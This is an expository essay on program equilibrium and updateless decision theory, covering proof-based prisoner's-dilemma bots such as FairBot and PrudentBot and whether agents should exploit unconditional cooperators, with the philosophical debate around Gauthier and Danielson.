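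FairBot cooperates only with programs that PA can prove cooperative, so an agent gets FairBot's cooperation only if the supposition in step 2 holds. An agent of the simplest kind can therefore get either 2 from each program, or 3 from CooperateBot and at most 1 from FairBot. Barasz and colleagues also show that letting the agent consult proofs about its own action makes no difference.

PrudentBot avoids the theorem by using DefectBot as a stand-in for itself. It is meant to cooperate only if its opponent would defect in response to defection, and it tests this by checking how the opponent treats DefectBot, a different program. The test can fail if the opponent defects against DefectBot's exact code and cooperates with everything else. PrudentBot then finds both of its proofs, cooperates and gets 2, even though the opponent would also have cooperated with a defecting program written differently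 from DefectBot. A UDT agent facing this opponent has *p* and *q* both equal to 1, so it defects and gets 3.

### When "if" does not mean dependence

A more direct test might be whether the agent's own cooperation implies the opponent's. Critch and colleagues study CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), a program that searches for a proof of this implication. CIMCIC is unexploitable, and it cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot.

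CIMCIC also cooperates with CooperateBot. In ordinary logic, "if X, then Y" is a material implication, which is false only when X is true and Y is false, so X and Y need not be connected. Because CooperateBot always cooperates, "if I cooperate, CooperateBot cooperates" is trivially true. CIMCIC proves this immediately, cooperates and gets a payoff of 2.

Requiring a proof that the opponent cooperates *if and only if* the agent does would not fix this. The agent would still cooperate with CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot would cooperate if the agent defected. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so "CooperateBot cooperates if and only if I do" reduces to "I cooperate". The agent therefore cooperates exactly if PA proves that it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove this, so the agent cooperates because of a match that its own cooperation creates.

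Material implication causes a different error in a related program, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that this program defects against every opponent, provided it can search long enough proofs, although Critch and colleagues gave it as an easy exercise to show that it cooperates with CooperateBot. An implication with a false first half is true, so if the program defects, the implication it is trying to prove is true whatever the opponent does. A proof that the program defects would thus yield a proof of the implication, which would make it defect. Löb's theorem then guarantees a proof that it defects.

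### A proof-based version of UDT

UDT compares the agent's options, whereas CIMCIC examines only what follows if it cooperates. Nesov's agent in *Controlling Constant Programs*, which looks for proofs that connect each possible decision to a result, suggests a version of UDT for program games:

```
ProofUDT(opponent):
    for each action, search for proofs of
        "if I take this action, I get u points"
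    take the action with the highest u
```

Against CooperateBot, PA can prove "if I defect, I get 3" and "if I cooperate, I get 2". An agent that acts on these two statements will defect, as UDT recommends.

Both statements are material implications, and the agent takes only one of the two actions. If it defects, "if I cooperate, I get *u*" is true for every value of *u*. A proof about the action the agent doesn't take may therefore be *spurious*, meaning that it is valid but doesn't show what that action would have led to.

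A spurious proof can even cause the choice that makes its conclusion true. Suppose the agent considers possible comparisons one at a time and acts on the first that it can prove. Against CooperateBot, the first on its list is "if I defect, I get 0, and if I cooperate, I get 2". If PA proves this, the agent cooperates. The claim about defecting is then true because the agent doesn't defect, and the claim about cooperating is true because CooperateBot cooperates. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if the comparison is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the comparison is provable, so the agent cooperates and gets 2.

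An extra rule blocks this argument by making the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. PA easily proves that defecting against CooperateBot earns 3. If PA also proved that defecting earns 0, it would prove that the agent doesn't defect. The rule would then make the agent defect, so PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, it therefore cannot prove that defecting earns 0, and the agent finds the correct comparison and defects.

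But the repaired agent still relies only on proofs about its own action and its opponent's, so the theorem about the simplest modal agents applies to it. Because the agent defects against CooperateBot, the theorem implies that PA cannot prove the agent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot therefore defects, and the agent gets at most 1 against it, compared with 2 for PrudentBot.

UDT needs logical counterfactuals, which remain an unsolved problem, and material implication is a poor substitute. Concluding that UDT defects against CooperateBot doesn't require solving this problem, because nothing in CooperateBot's code could vary with the agent's choice. UDT's behavior is harder to determine against FairBot, whose action depends on what Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove about the agent.

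PrudentBot is a fixed program that cooperates with its copies and with FairBot, exploits CooperateBot, and is never exploited. UDT's choices against these opponents are therefore compatible with one another. However, PrudentBot does not implement UDT. Its code contains neither payoffs nor a prior, so it would run the same two tests if mutual cooperation were worth 1.01 points instead of 2. With that payoff, a UDT agent would cooperate with a predictor whose two kinds of error were equally likely only if the dependence were more than 0.99.

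The program game also does not distinguish UDT from CDT, because the two theories disagree only about choices made too late to affect the other player. Suppose a player who follows CDT knows that the other player has submitted FairBot. If she submits DefectBot, FairBot reads it and defects, and she gets 1. If she submits PrudentBot, she gets 2. Her choice of program causally affects what FairBot does, so under CDT she should also submit a program that cooperates. She is in the same position as Soares and Fallenstein's CDT agent that can rewrite its code before someone copies it.

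Barasz and colleagues say their results show only that this type of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. The programs rely on a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and even versions with limited searches might need impossibly long computations. Barasz and colleagues see only a slight resemblance between programs reading each other's code and people reading one another's intentions.

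### Limited and randomised searches

FairBot as defined above is not a runnable program, because no procedure can decide in general whether PA proves a given statement. Critch therefore studied a version that searches only proofs of up to *k* characters. If *k* is too small to prove anything, this FairBot defects against everyone. It gets 3 even from CooperateBot, because the short proof that CooperateBot cooperates is still longer than *k* characters. With a large enough *k*, two of these FairBots cooperate, which Critch proves using a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

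It is not known how large *k* must be for two FairBots to cooperate. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem. A program that tries every string in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that if the right proof happened to be the first string tried, both programs would finish in a fraction of a second.

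PrudentBot is harder to limit in this way, and in 2022 Critch and colleagues listed whether a bounded version exists as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have since constructed one and checked its results with the proof assistant Lean. With a large enough limit *k*, the bounded version defects against CooperateBot and gets 3. It is still an open question whether it also cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies.

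The obstacle is again the DefectBot test. To show that a FairBot with limit *k* defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove, in at most *k* characters, that a search through all proofs of up to *k* characters finds nothing. The unlimited version could assume PA's consistency by moving to PA+1, but a bounded program can only increase its limit. If the proof fits, the bounded PrudentBot gets 2 against FairBot or a copy of itself. Otherwise, both players defect and get 1. Proving that it fits would settle an open problem in logic about how briefly a system can prove that it has no short contradictions.

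Simulation also becomes workable if the program sometimes acts without simulating. The "ε-grounded FairBot", which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019, does this:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run the opponent's code against GroundedFairBot
               and copy its action
```

When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one simulation cooperates without starting another. The simulation that started it copies that result, and so on back to the original programs, so both cooperate.

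An opponent that always defects gets 3 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. This is more than the 2 points for mutual cooperation if ε is greater than 1/2. GroundedFairBot's *p* is 1 and its *q* is ε, so its dependence is 1 − ε, which exceeds 1/2 only if ε is below 1/2.

In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proves that FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and GroundedFairBot all cooperate with one another. PrudentBot needs one adjustment, because GroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The adjusted test requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least p, where p is set no higher than 1 − ε. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four.

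Two designers can therefore choose quite different methods without agreeing beforehand and still get 2 each. FairBot, CIMCIC and GroundedFairBot cooperate with CooperateBot and get 2, while PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3.

### Variants based on Payor's lemma

More recently, researchers have looked for a simpler route to cooperation than Löb's theorem, and for a version of PrudentBot that doesn't consult DefectBot. They start from a lemma by James Payor, which *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains using a group of people. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. By the lemma, if PA proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then PA proves *x*. The first formula means that the members are willing to cooperate if they can prove that a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation.

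*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* proves the lemma in six lines:

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), because an implication with a true second half is true.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), because a proof of *x* can be extended by step 1.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, by assumption.
4. □*x* → *x*, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because PA has just proved step 4.
6. *x*, from steps 3 and 5.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one needs no specially constructed sentence that refers to itself.

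A FairBot based on the lemma cooperates if it can prove "if PA proves that I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". Two such programs cooperate with each other, but they also cooperate with CooperateBot, because the implication is again trivially true.

One proposal for a new PrudentBot added a second condition, a proof of "if PA proves that I defect, the opponent defects". This condition is meant to test directly for what PrudentBot checks using DefectBot. The new program does defect against CooperateBot, but its proposer later noticed a serious problem, which is that it also defects against FairBot. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would find a proof of anything and cooperate, so PA cannot prove that FairBot would defect.

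Moving the new condition to PA+1, as in the original PrudentBot, makes the program cooperate with FairBot but also with CooperateBot. Against CooperateBot, the program defects only if one of its searches fails, and a consistent PA never proves that such a search fails. PA+1 can therefore prove that PA has no proof of the program's defection. It can then also prove "if PA proves that I defect, CooperateBot defects", because the first half is false.

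Both attempts fail because each program relies only on proofs about its own action and its opponent's. The theorem of Barasz and colleagues shows that no such program can get both 2 from FairBot and 3 from CooperateBot. A PrudentBot that doesn't consult a third program would have to work differently, for instance by taking the length of each proof into account.

One suggested program looks for longer and longer proofs that one of its actions would get the opponent to cooperate. If it first finds a proof that cooperating would do so, it searches a little further for a proof that defecting would too, and defects if it finds one. This extra search keeps it from cooperating with CooperateBot merely because that proof was easier to find. The search also has a fixed limit, so an opponent can verify that the program will stop looking for a way to exploit it. The proposer had not yet checked whether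 this works.

Another suggestion is to change what the program does when its proof searches fail. PrudentBot defects against any opponent it can't analyse, including one that would have responded to its choice. The changed program would exploit an opponent only after proving that the opponent would cooperate even with a program that provably defects. A program with limited computing power would then be less likely to treat a more sophisticated opponent as one that ignores its choice.

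## Whether a scripted cooperator is a player or part of the environment

One defence of exploiting CooperateBot is that it isn't really a player. The argument runs as follows:

1. UDT's advice depends only on how outcomes vary with the agent's policy.
2. A scripted agent's action does not vary with that policy.
3. A scripted agent therefore enters the calculation in the same way as the weather.
4. So there is nobody to cooperate with.

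The steps about the calculation are sound, with some qualifications, and they are enough to explain why a UDT agent defects, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. UDT treats even an exact copy of the agent as part of the environment, and the agent still cooperates with it. Unlike the weather, a person whose action is fixed can also be worse off because of what the agent does.

### How a fixed action enters the calculation

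UDT chooses the policy with the highest score, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change its choice. Defecting earns the agent 1 point against DefectBot and 3 against CooperateBot, while cooperating earns it 0 and 2. CooperateBot's cooperation therefore adds two points to both options, and defecting is still one point better. Good weather that added two points to both options would also leave the choice unchanged.

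A scripted player's fixed action can affect which choice is best for the agent, just as the forecast can affect whether someone takes an umbrella. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Philipps (1994) explains in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* that Chicken differs from the prisoner's dilemma because mutual defection is the worst outcome for each player. Swapping the two lowest payoffs in the usual prisoner's dilemma table produces such a game, with 0 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating with a defector. A UDT agent drives straight on against a driver who always swerves, getting 3 instead of 2, and swerves against one who never does, getting 1 instead of 0.

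Philipps also applies the game to two Dutch farmers whose fields lie behind the same dike. If one will never help reinforce it before a storm, the other does best by doing all the work.

So UDT recommends the best response to whatever the script is, rather than always defecting against scripted opponents. In a prisoner's dilemma, the best response to every script is defection. In Chicken, the same approach makes the agent yield only to opponents scripted not to yield. Philipps calls players like this "the Bully" and finds it disturbing that they prosper.

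### The cold virus

Barasz and colleagues support the comparison with the environment by describing a prisoner's dilemma against a cold. A patient has to decide whether to go out in public, and would rather stay at home than infect her friends. But the virus has a "choice" too. It could mutate and make her so ill that she had to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak. If the virus's payoff is how far it spreads, one can fill in the table like this, with the patient's payoff first:

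| | Virus stays mild | Virus becomes severe |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient goes out** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Patient stays at home** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Going out with a cold, and so risking infecting friends, counts as cooperating with the virus. The virus cooperates by staying mild, and because cold viruses are very unlikely to mutate to become more severe, it is the CooperateBot in this example. Nobody would therefore infect her friends to repay the virus.

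Barasz and colleagues admit that the example is facetious. They also note that making the host sicker has usually given cold viruses fewer chances to spread. If so, the virus's payoffs in the table are wrong and a real virus isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. This doesn't affect the patient's decision, which depends on her own payoffs and on whether the virus would act differently if she did, not on what would be good for the virus.

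The example matters because the world "does not come with conveniently labeled 'agents'". Viruses, governments and many other things show signs of pursuing goals, and Barasz and colleagues argue that almost any of them would count as a CooperateBot in some game. Someone who felt obliged to cooperate with every cooperator would therefore have obligations to nearly everything that could have harmed her but didn't. Even a bridge that stayed up might count as a cooperator if someone described its collapse as defection. The patient avoids this problem by considering only what depends on her choice, because describing the virus differently doesn't change how it responds to her.

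Barasz and colleagues say that one might well negotiate with a virus if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. They also say that someone who cared about viruses nearly as much as about her healthy friends would not be in a prisoner's dilemma, because her payoffs would be different. They add that both considerations apply far more to human beings than to viruses.

That concession limits what the example shows. A cold virus ignores the patient's choice, but it also has no plans and cannot suffer, which may be why nobody minds defecting against it. Suppose we replace the virus with a devoted friend who will help the patient whatever the patient does. The payoffs in the patient's row of the table and the dependence of 0 could stay exactly the same. If those payoffs include everything the patient cares about, UDT still recommends defecting. Few people would accept this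 as readily as they accept staying at home with a cold.

### Bad play and the unlucky bridge expert

Game theorists have given another reason to defect that doesn't depend on whether the opponent is an agent. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning "superrationality". J. V. Howard compared the players to two good students, who must get the same answer to the same sum.

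The assumption that an opponent reasons as the player does resembles UDT's reason for cooperating with a copy, but it fails if a player applies it to everyone. She would then cooperate with CooperateBot and get 2 instead of 3, and with DefectBot and get 0 instead of 1.

The game theorist Ken Binmore warned against this assumption in 1987, in a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote. He compared a player who allows only for opponents like herself to the "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses, but explains that his play was correct and would have won if his opponents had also played correctly. Binmore concluded that rational behaviour should include "the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents".

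Binmore thought it irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even for machines that can read each other's code. A player who agrees with him defects against everyone, so they need no special ability to exploit CooperateBot. His demand is harder to meet for a theory such as UDT, which recommends cooperating with some opponents and so must distinguish them from the rest.

UDT passes the test without having to judge that anyone has played badly. CooperateBot may do exactly what its designer wanted, for example if the designer hoped to benefit whoever played against it. DefectBot plays as Binmore would advise. A UDT agent defects against both bots because neither bot's action depends on the agent's.

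### Sorting the world in advance

The comparison with the weather suggests that an agent should begin by sorting the world into players and environment. Some formal versions of timeless decision theory (TDT) require this. One, written for games between programs, receives the other player's code separately from the game's code. A critic objected that someone then has to divide the world into the agent, other agents and "dumb matter" before the theory is of any use. The critic argued that the world doesn't divide cleanly into these parts, and that the theory should at least acknowledge the problem of recognizing oneself and other agents.

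How serious this objection is depends on what happens when someone misclassifies an opponent. The TDT program compares four simple rules for a prisoner's dilemma: always cooperate, always defect, match the opponent's predicted action, or do the opposite. It finds the rule that would earn the most from this opponent, checks that the opponent would treat the program the same way it would treat that rule, and acts on it. Against CooperateBot, the best rules lead to defection and earn 3. Against a copy of the program, the best rule is to match the opponent's predicted action, which earns 2.

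Counting CooperateBot as part of the environment instead of as a player makes its cooperation a fixed rule of the game. The program then chooses between 3 points for defecting and 2 for cooperating, so it still defects. But if the copy is counted as part of the environment and the program holds the copy's action fixed, the program defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1 point instead of 2. The opposite mistake, treating part of the environment as a player, wastes some computation but loses no points. An agent that can't be sure which is which is therefore safer if it starts by assuming that anything might depend on its choice.

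UDT does not need to sort things into players and environment. In Dai's 2009 statement, other agents are parts of the program that represents the world, so a two-player game becomes a one-player game with a complicated environment. The agent's copy and the contents of the closed box in Newcomb's problem are both part of the environment in this sense, yet both vary with what the agent decides. UDT therefore has no reason to defect against something merely because it is part of the environment.

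One researcher who works on UDT would like all of game theory to follow this pattern, as an application of ordinary decision theory with no special reasoning for other agents. The usual theory assumes that players know which equilibrium they are in, without explaining how they could have found out. Another researcher replied that game theory never required special reasoning, since it applies however players reason, and even if they don't reason at all. For example, it applies to the side-blotched lizard, which has three mating variants.

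For scripted opponents, UDT already provides the single method the researcher wants, because predicting what CooperateBot will do is the same kind of problem as predicting the weather. Games between two UDT agents are much harder, because each tries to choose its policy based on how the other will respond. The researcher thinks UDT has no general account of how the two could reach a good outcome together.

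### A graded test

Dependence can replace the sorting of opponents into players and environment because it comes in degrees. With the usual payoffs, the agent's best action changes at a dependence of 0.5. But an opponent at 0.51 is almost the same as one at 0.49, so crossing the threshold doesn't turn part of the environment into a player. The threshold also changes with the payoffs. A dependence of 0.3 is too low for cooperation with these payoffs, yet it is 300 times what the agent needs to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If "player" meant something worth cooperating with, the same opponent would be a player in one game and part of the environment in another.

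This test answers only half of the critic's objection to TDT. The agent no longer has to recognize other agents, but it still has to recognize itself, since it can't work out what depends on its decision procedure without knowing where that procedure appears. The unsolved problem of logical counterfactuals affects this step.

### Unresponsive, not an agent, or of no account

Calling CooperateBot part of the environment could mean that it doesn't respond to the agent's choice, that it isn't an agent, or that its interests don't count. People easily slide from one of these claims to another, because all three are true of rocks and viruses. They come apart for other opponents:

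| Opponent | Responds to the agent's choice? | Pursues goals? | Do its interests count in the agent's payoffs? | UDT agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock marked "cooperate" | No | No | No | Defect |
| Person who cooperates with everyone | No | Yes | No | Defect |
| Machine that scans the agent and copies its predicted choice | Yes | No | No | Cooperate |
| Paperclip maximizer that runs the agent's decision procedure | Yes | Yes | No | Cooperate |

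The agent's action depends on the entry in the responsiveness column. The scanning machine may have no goals and nothing to lose, but defecting against it would earn the agent 1 instead of 2. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer has a goal that humanity does not value. If the maximizer runs the same decision procedure as humanity's representative, the representative should still cooperate, because that saves two billion lives instead of one billion.

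Neither of the other claims supports defection by itself. An opponent's lack of goals doesn't matter if its action depends on the agent's, as the scanning machine shows. Indifference to an opponent's interests doesn't justify defecting against it either, since a UDT agent cooperates with its own copy without giving any weight to the copy's payoff.

Interests can still change the verdict through the payoffs. An agent that cares enough about CooperateBot's points will cooperate with it even though the bot's dependence is 0. Anyone who thinks a UDT agent *ought* to exploit a trusting person therefore has to argue that that person's losses matter little, and the person's failure to respond to the agent's choice is no evidence of that.

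CooperateBot is "nobody to cooperate with" only in the sense that the agent can't affect whether the bot cooperates. The agent may still be able to help or harm somebody.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizers and unconditional cooperators

Philosophers disagreed about exploiting unconditional cooperators long before UDT existed. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest. A "straightforward maximizer" always takes the action that is best for her at the time, so others who expect this defect against her. A constrained maximizer is disposed to cooperate with cooperators. If others can recognize this disposition, they cooperate with her, and she ends up better off even though she gives up the extra point for defecting in each game.

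The constrained maximizer's disposition can be read narrowly or broadly. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, describes it as cooperating with those she recognizes as similarly constrained, which seems to exclude someone who cooperates with everyone. Philipps and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy take the broader reading, on which she cooperates with anyone who would cooperate with her and so does not exploit unconditional cooperators.

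Danielson found a gap in the case for the broader rule. Restraint benefits an agent only by winning cooperation that she would otherwise lose, and an unconditional cooperator would have cooperated with her anyway. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator therefore exploits unconditional cooperators, because it cooperates only with those who would otherwise defect. *The Visible Hand of Morality* (1988), Danielson's review of Gauthier's book, credits the strategy to the game theorist Nigel Howard.

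Philipps illustrates the difference with two merchants. The constrained maximizer always sells at a fair price, though she doesn't give her goods away. The reciprocal cooperator sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

MacIntosh's main question about Gauthier bears on why the first merchant is generous. Her disposition might be a permanent psychological mechanism that makes her cooperate whatever she prefers at the time. In that case she would have done better to acquire a more discriminating mechanism that overcharged customers who never bargain. MacIntosh favours another reading, that the disposition is a new preference for cooperating. If that preference extends to customers who never bargain and is strong enough, she gets more of what she wants by charging them a fair price, and she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma with them. The original payoffs give her no reason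 to charge them fairly on either reading.

### Whether the reciprocal cooperator is a moral monster

Gauthier, for whom exploitation was a central concern, replied that Danielson's reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". In *Moral Artifice* (1988), a reply to his reviewers, he quotes Annette Baier's remark that he rightly sees the dangers of exploitation in a morality based on kinship and affection. A theory that allowed people to exploit those who are reliably kind would bring back much the same danger.

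But Gauthier's theory protects people only because others gain by cooperating with them. A critic has objected that it therefore offers nothing to those too weak to be useful, while it would protect a machine without consciousness if the machine were worth bargaining with. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, suggests that Gauthier's argument may work only for a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, who are not rational actors. The newcomer's disposition benefits it only if those rules respond to that disposition. Even in Gauthier's theory, then, restraint benefits an actor because others respond to it, and those others need not be rational or able to suffer.

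Danielson answered the charge of monstrosity with an evolutionary argument. Constrained maximizers help unconditional cooperators survive, and straightforward maximizers thrive by exploiting those cooperators. For example, suppose that players with the usual payoffs meet at random and recognize each other's strategies. Half the population cooperates unconditionally, 20% are straightforward maximizers, and the remaining 30% are either all constrained maximizers or all reciprocal cooperators.

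| Average payoff of | If the 30% are constrained maximizers | If the 30% are reciprocal cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperators | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| The 30% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Straightforward maximizers | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the first population, straightforward maximizers do best and will spread if successful strategies become more common. More generally, let *u* be the share of unconditional cooperators and *c* the share of constrained maximizers. Straightforward maximizers average 1 + 2*u* and constrained maximizers average 1 + *u* + *c*, so the former do better whenever *u* is greater than *c*. If a share *r* of reciprocal cooperators replaces the constrained maximizers, the reciprocal cooperators average 1 + 2*u* + *r*. This is always more than straightforward maximizers get, because both exploit unconditional cooperators but reciprocal cooperators also cooperate with one another.

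The unconditional cooperators lose out, with their average falling from 1.6 to 1.0, and the average for the whole population falls from 1.74 to 1.59. Once these cooperators and the straightforward maximizers have died out, everyone gets 2. Philipps compares the process to a farmer killing all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. Applied to people, he writes, it would mean getting rid of asylum-seekers to deprive neo-Nazis of their main target. He concludes that the attempt to deduce morality from rationality has failed, but he takes Danielson's work seriously because arguments of this pattern keep recurring in law and politics.

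People can abandon a strategy and survive, as a customer does when he learns to bargain. The comparison with rabbits overlooks this because it assumes that a strategy disappears only when the people who follow it do. Jeremy Bentham defended usury on similar grounds in the late 18th century, arguing that usurers shake people out of their sluggishness and make them responsible for themselves. Partly because of his influence, the German criminal code of 1871 at first contained no offence of usury, but legislators soon added one. Bentham's defence doesn't apply to someone who can't learn to protect himself, such as a small child, and the comparison with rabbits is still fair in that case.

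In the 1988 review, Danielson cautioned that reciprocal cooperation had not yet been tested against the unexpected deviousness of a tournament, and noted that for repeated games he had himself argued for a version of conditional cooperation instead. His *Artificial Morality* (1992) describes programs that do better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. *No Place to Hide* (1996) sums up his amendment to Gauthier by saying that nice guys finish first, though not necessarily the nicest.

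A UDT agent doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because in a single game against CooperateBot it defects for the extra point, regardless of any effect on the population. If it did care about such effects, they could even count against defecting, provided the loss to unconditional cooperators outweighed the later gains. The evolutionary argument is an answer to Gauthier's charge only for someone who already accepts that a better population later can justify exploiting trusting people now.

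## Choosing a policy before knowing the opponent

The main exception to the basic verdict that UDT defects against scripted cooperators arises when an agent may also meet opponents who care how it treats them. A UDT agent uses its prior to choose its whole policy at once, so how it treats a rock marked "cooperate" is part of the same choice as how it treats everyone else. If enough of its possible opponents would refuse to cooperate with an agent that exploits rocks, its best policy is to cooperate with rocks as well.

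### Rocks and judges

Soares gives an example in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Suppose an agent will play one game against a random opponent. There is a 10% chance that it will meet a rock marked "cooperate". Otherwise it will meet someone who cooperates only if the agent cooperates with them and would also have cooperated with a rock. These opponents act as judges of how the agent treats rocks. The agent can see whether it has met a rock or a judge, so it has four policies:

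| Policy | Payoff from a rock (10%) | Payoff from a judge (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Defect against both | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Cooperate with rocks, defect against judges | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Defect against rocks, cooperate with judges | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |

If the agent defects against both, the judges defect too, and it averages 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.2. Cooperating only with judges is worse, because they defect against anyone who would exploit a rock. A UDT agent therefore cooperates with both and gets 2, even though its payoffs give no weight to rocks and a rock's move still doesn't depend on the agent's choice.

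UDT 1.0 could go wrong here because it picks one action at a time. If the agent expects to defect against judges, it scores 1.1 by cooperating with rocks and 1.2 by defecting. If it expects to defect against rocks, it scores 0.3 by cooperating with judges and 1.2 by defecting. Each expectation supports the other, so the agent can get stuck defecting against both, which scores 1.2. UDT 1.1 avoids this by comparing whole policies.

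Let *s* be the share of rocks in the population and *j* the share of judges. An agent that switches from defecting against both to cooperating with both loses a point whenever it meets a rock and gains one whenever it meets a judge. Switching therefore raises its expected score if *j* > *s*. If there are only rocks and judges, the judges must make up more than half the population. If there are also opponents who don't care how the agent treats rocks, the judges only have to outnumber the rocks. In a population with 5% rocks, 10% judges and 85% exact copies of the agent, for example, a UDT agent cooperates with everyone.

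For other payoffs, the condition is

*j*(*R* − *P*) > *s*(*T* − *R*)

If mutual cooperation were worth 1.01 points instead of 2, an agent would lose 1.99 points by cooperating with a rock and gain only 0.01 by cooperating with a judge. Judges would then have to outnumber rocks by more than 199 to 1 for cooperating to be the better policy.

### Why an agent that updates defects

An agent that updates on meeting a rock rules out the possibility that its opponent is a judge. It would then get 2 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so it defects. A judge can predict this, so it defects whenever it meets such an agent. Over the whole distribution of opponents, the updating agent averages 1.2 points, compared with 2 for the UDT agent.

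This has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, in which the agent pays on heads because of what it would have received on tails. The UDT agent gives up a point in the 10% of cases where it meets a rock in order to gain a point in the other 90%. When it does meet a rock, it loses the point and gains nothing in return. Anyone who thinks it is irrational to pay the mugger will have the same objection to cooperating with the rock.

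The objection is weaker if the agent plays many games in the same world, because after meeting a rock it may still meet a judge later. Even a CDT agent would cooperate with the rock if judges were watching and would act on what they saw. If the judges only predicted the agent's choice without watching it, a CDT agent would defect, but an agent that treats its choice as settling those predictions would cooperate, whether or not it updates. The agent needs to be updateless only when seeing the rock rules out the judges, as it does in a single game.

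### When the opponent's type is hidden

So far, the agent could tell a rock from a judge. If it can't tell which kind of opponent it faces, it has to treat them all alike, so its policy is again a single action.

Suppose a share *r* of opponents are perfect conditional cooperators, who predict the agent's action without error and cooperate if they expect it to cooperate. A share *a* always cooperate and a share *d* always defect, so *r* + *a* + *d* = 1. The expected payoffs are:

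- Cooperate: 2*r* + 2*a*
- Defect: *r* + 3*a* + *d*

Cooperating is better if *r* > *a* + *d*, which means *r* must exceed 1/2. The split between scripted cooperators and scripted defectors doesn't matter, because defecting gains one point against either. This condition is the earlier dependence test applied to a mixed population. The chance that a random opponent cooperates is *r* + *a* if the agent cooperates and *a* if it defects, so the dependence is *r*.

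In a population of 60% conditional cooperators, 30% CooperateBots and 10% DefectBots, cooperating earns an average of 1.8 and defecting earns 1.6. The agent therefore cooperates with everyone, including CooperateBots it would have exploited if it had recognized them. Recognizing every opponent would raise its average to 2.2, if nobody punished it for using that information.

Less accurate predictors have to be more common. If the conditional cooperators are right only 80% of the time, each has a dependence of 0.6, and they must make up more than five sixths of the population.

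An agent may have only partial evidence about its opponent's identity. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each of eight programs a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. Each program cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it would normally cooperate with reached a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, full cooperation became an equilibrium once the evidence removed 14% of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity. With a threshold of 90%, the figure rose to 66%, and with a threshold of 100% the programs needed complete information. These programs followed fixed rules and did not choose policies as UDT does, but the results show how much cooperation can depend on what players know about each other.

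### Judging agents by how they treat CooperateBot

Whether to expect judges is a separate question. A participant in an online discussion of UDT proposed defecting against anyone who defects against CooperateBot and cooperating with everyone else. The participant thought people behave fairly similarly, since they dislike those who take advantage of the innocent. The rule is also easy to apply because it requires only one prediction about the opponent. An agent loses little by cooperating with CooperateBots if they are rare, and the participant expected them to be rare because so many other strategies exploit them.

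A UDT agent will cooperate with CooperateBot if its prior includes enough opponents who follow this rule, so that those opponents will cooperate with it. Someone objected that the rule would mean defecting against UDT agents, since they defect against CooperateBot, but that isn't true of UDT agents with such a prior.

The agent will also exploit opponents who follow the rule, because the rule doesn't check how the agent treats *them*. Duclaux and colleagues include one such program, TitForTatBot, which simulates its opponent playing against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. An agent that cooperates with CooperateBot can defect against TitForTatBot and get 3 points from it, while an agent that defects against both gets only 1 from TitForTatBot. The agent gives up one point with each CooperateBot to gain two with each TitForTatBot. This raises its total score if TitForTatBots are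 more than half as common as CooperateBots. Soares's judges avoid being exploited by also requiring the agent to cooperate with them.

An agent facing CooperateBot may be inside TitForTatBot's simulation, in which case its move decides what TitForTatBot does in the real game. An updating agent that takes this possibility seriously therefore also has a reason to cooperate. It does not have this reason if a judge evaluates it by proof, without running the agent.

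Simulation can go further than one step. Call CooperateBot level 0, and let the program at each higher level simulate its opponent against the program one level below and copy the opponent's move. TitForTatBot is level 1. The table compares three policies, the first of which is PrudentBot's:

| Opponent | Defect against all levels | Defect only against level 0 | Cooperate with all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
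| Level 0 (CooperateBot) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Level 1 (TitForTatBot) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Level 2 and above | 1 | 2 | 2 |

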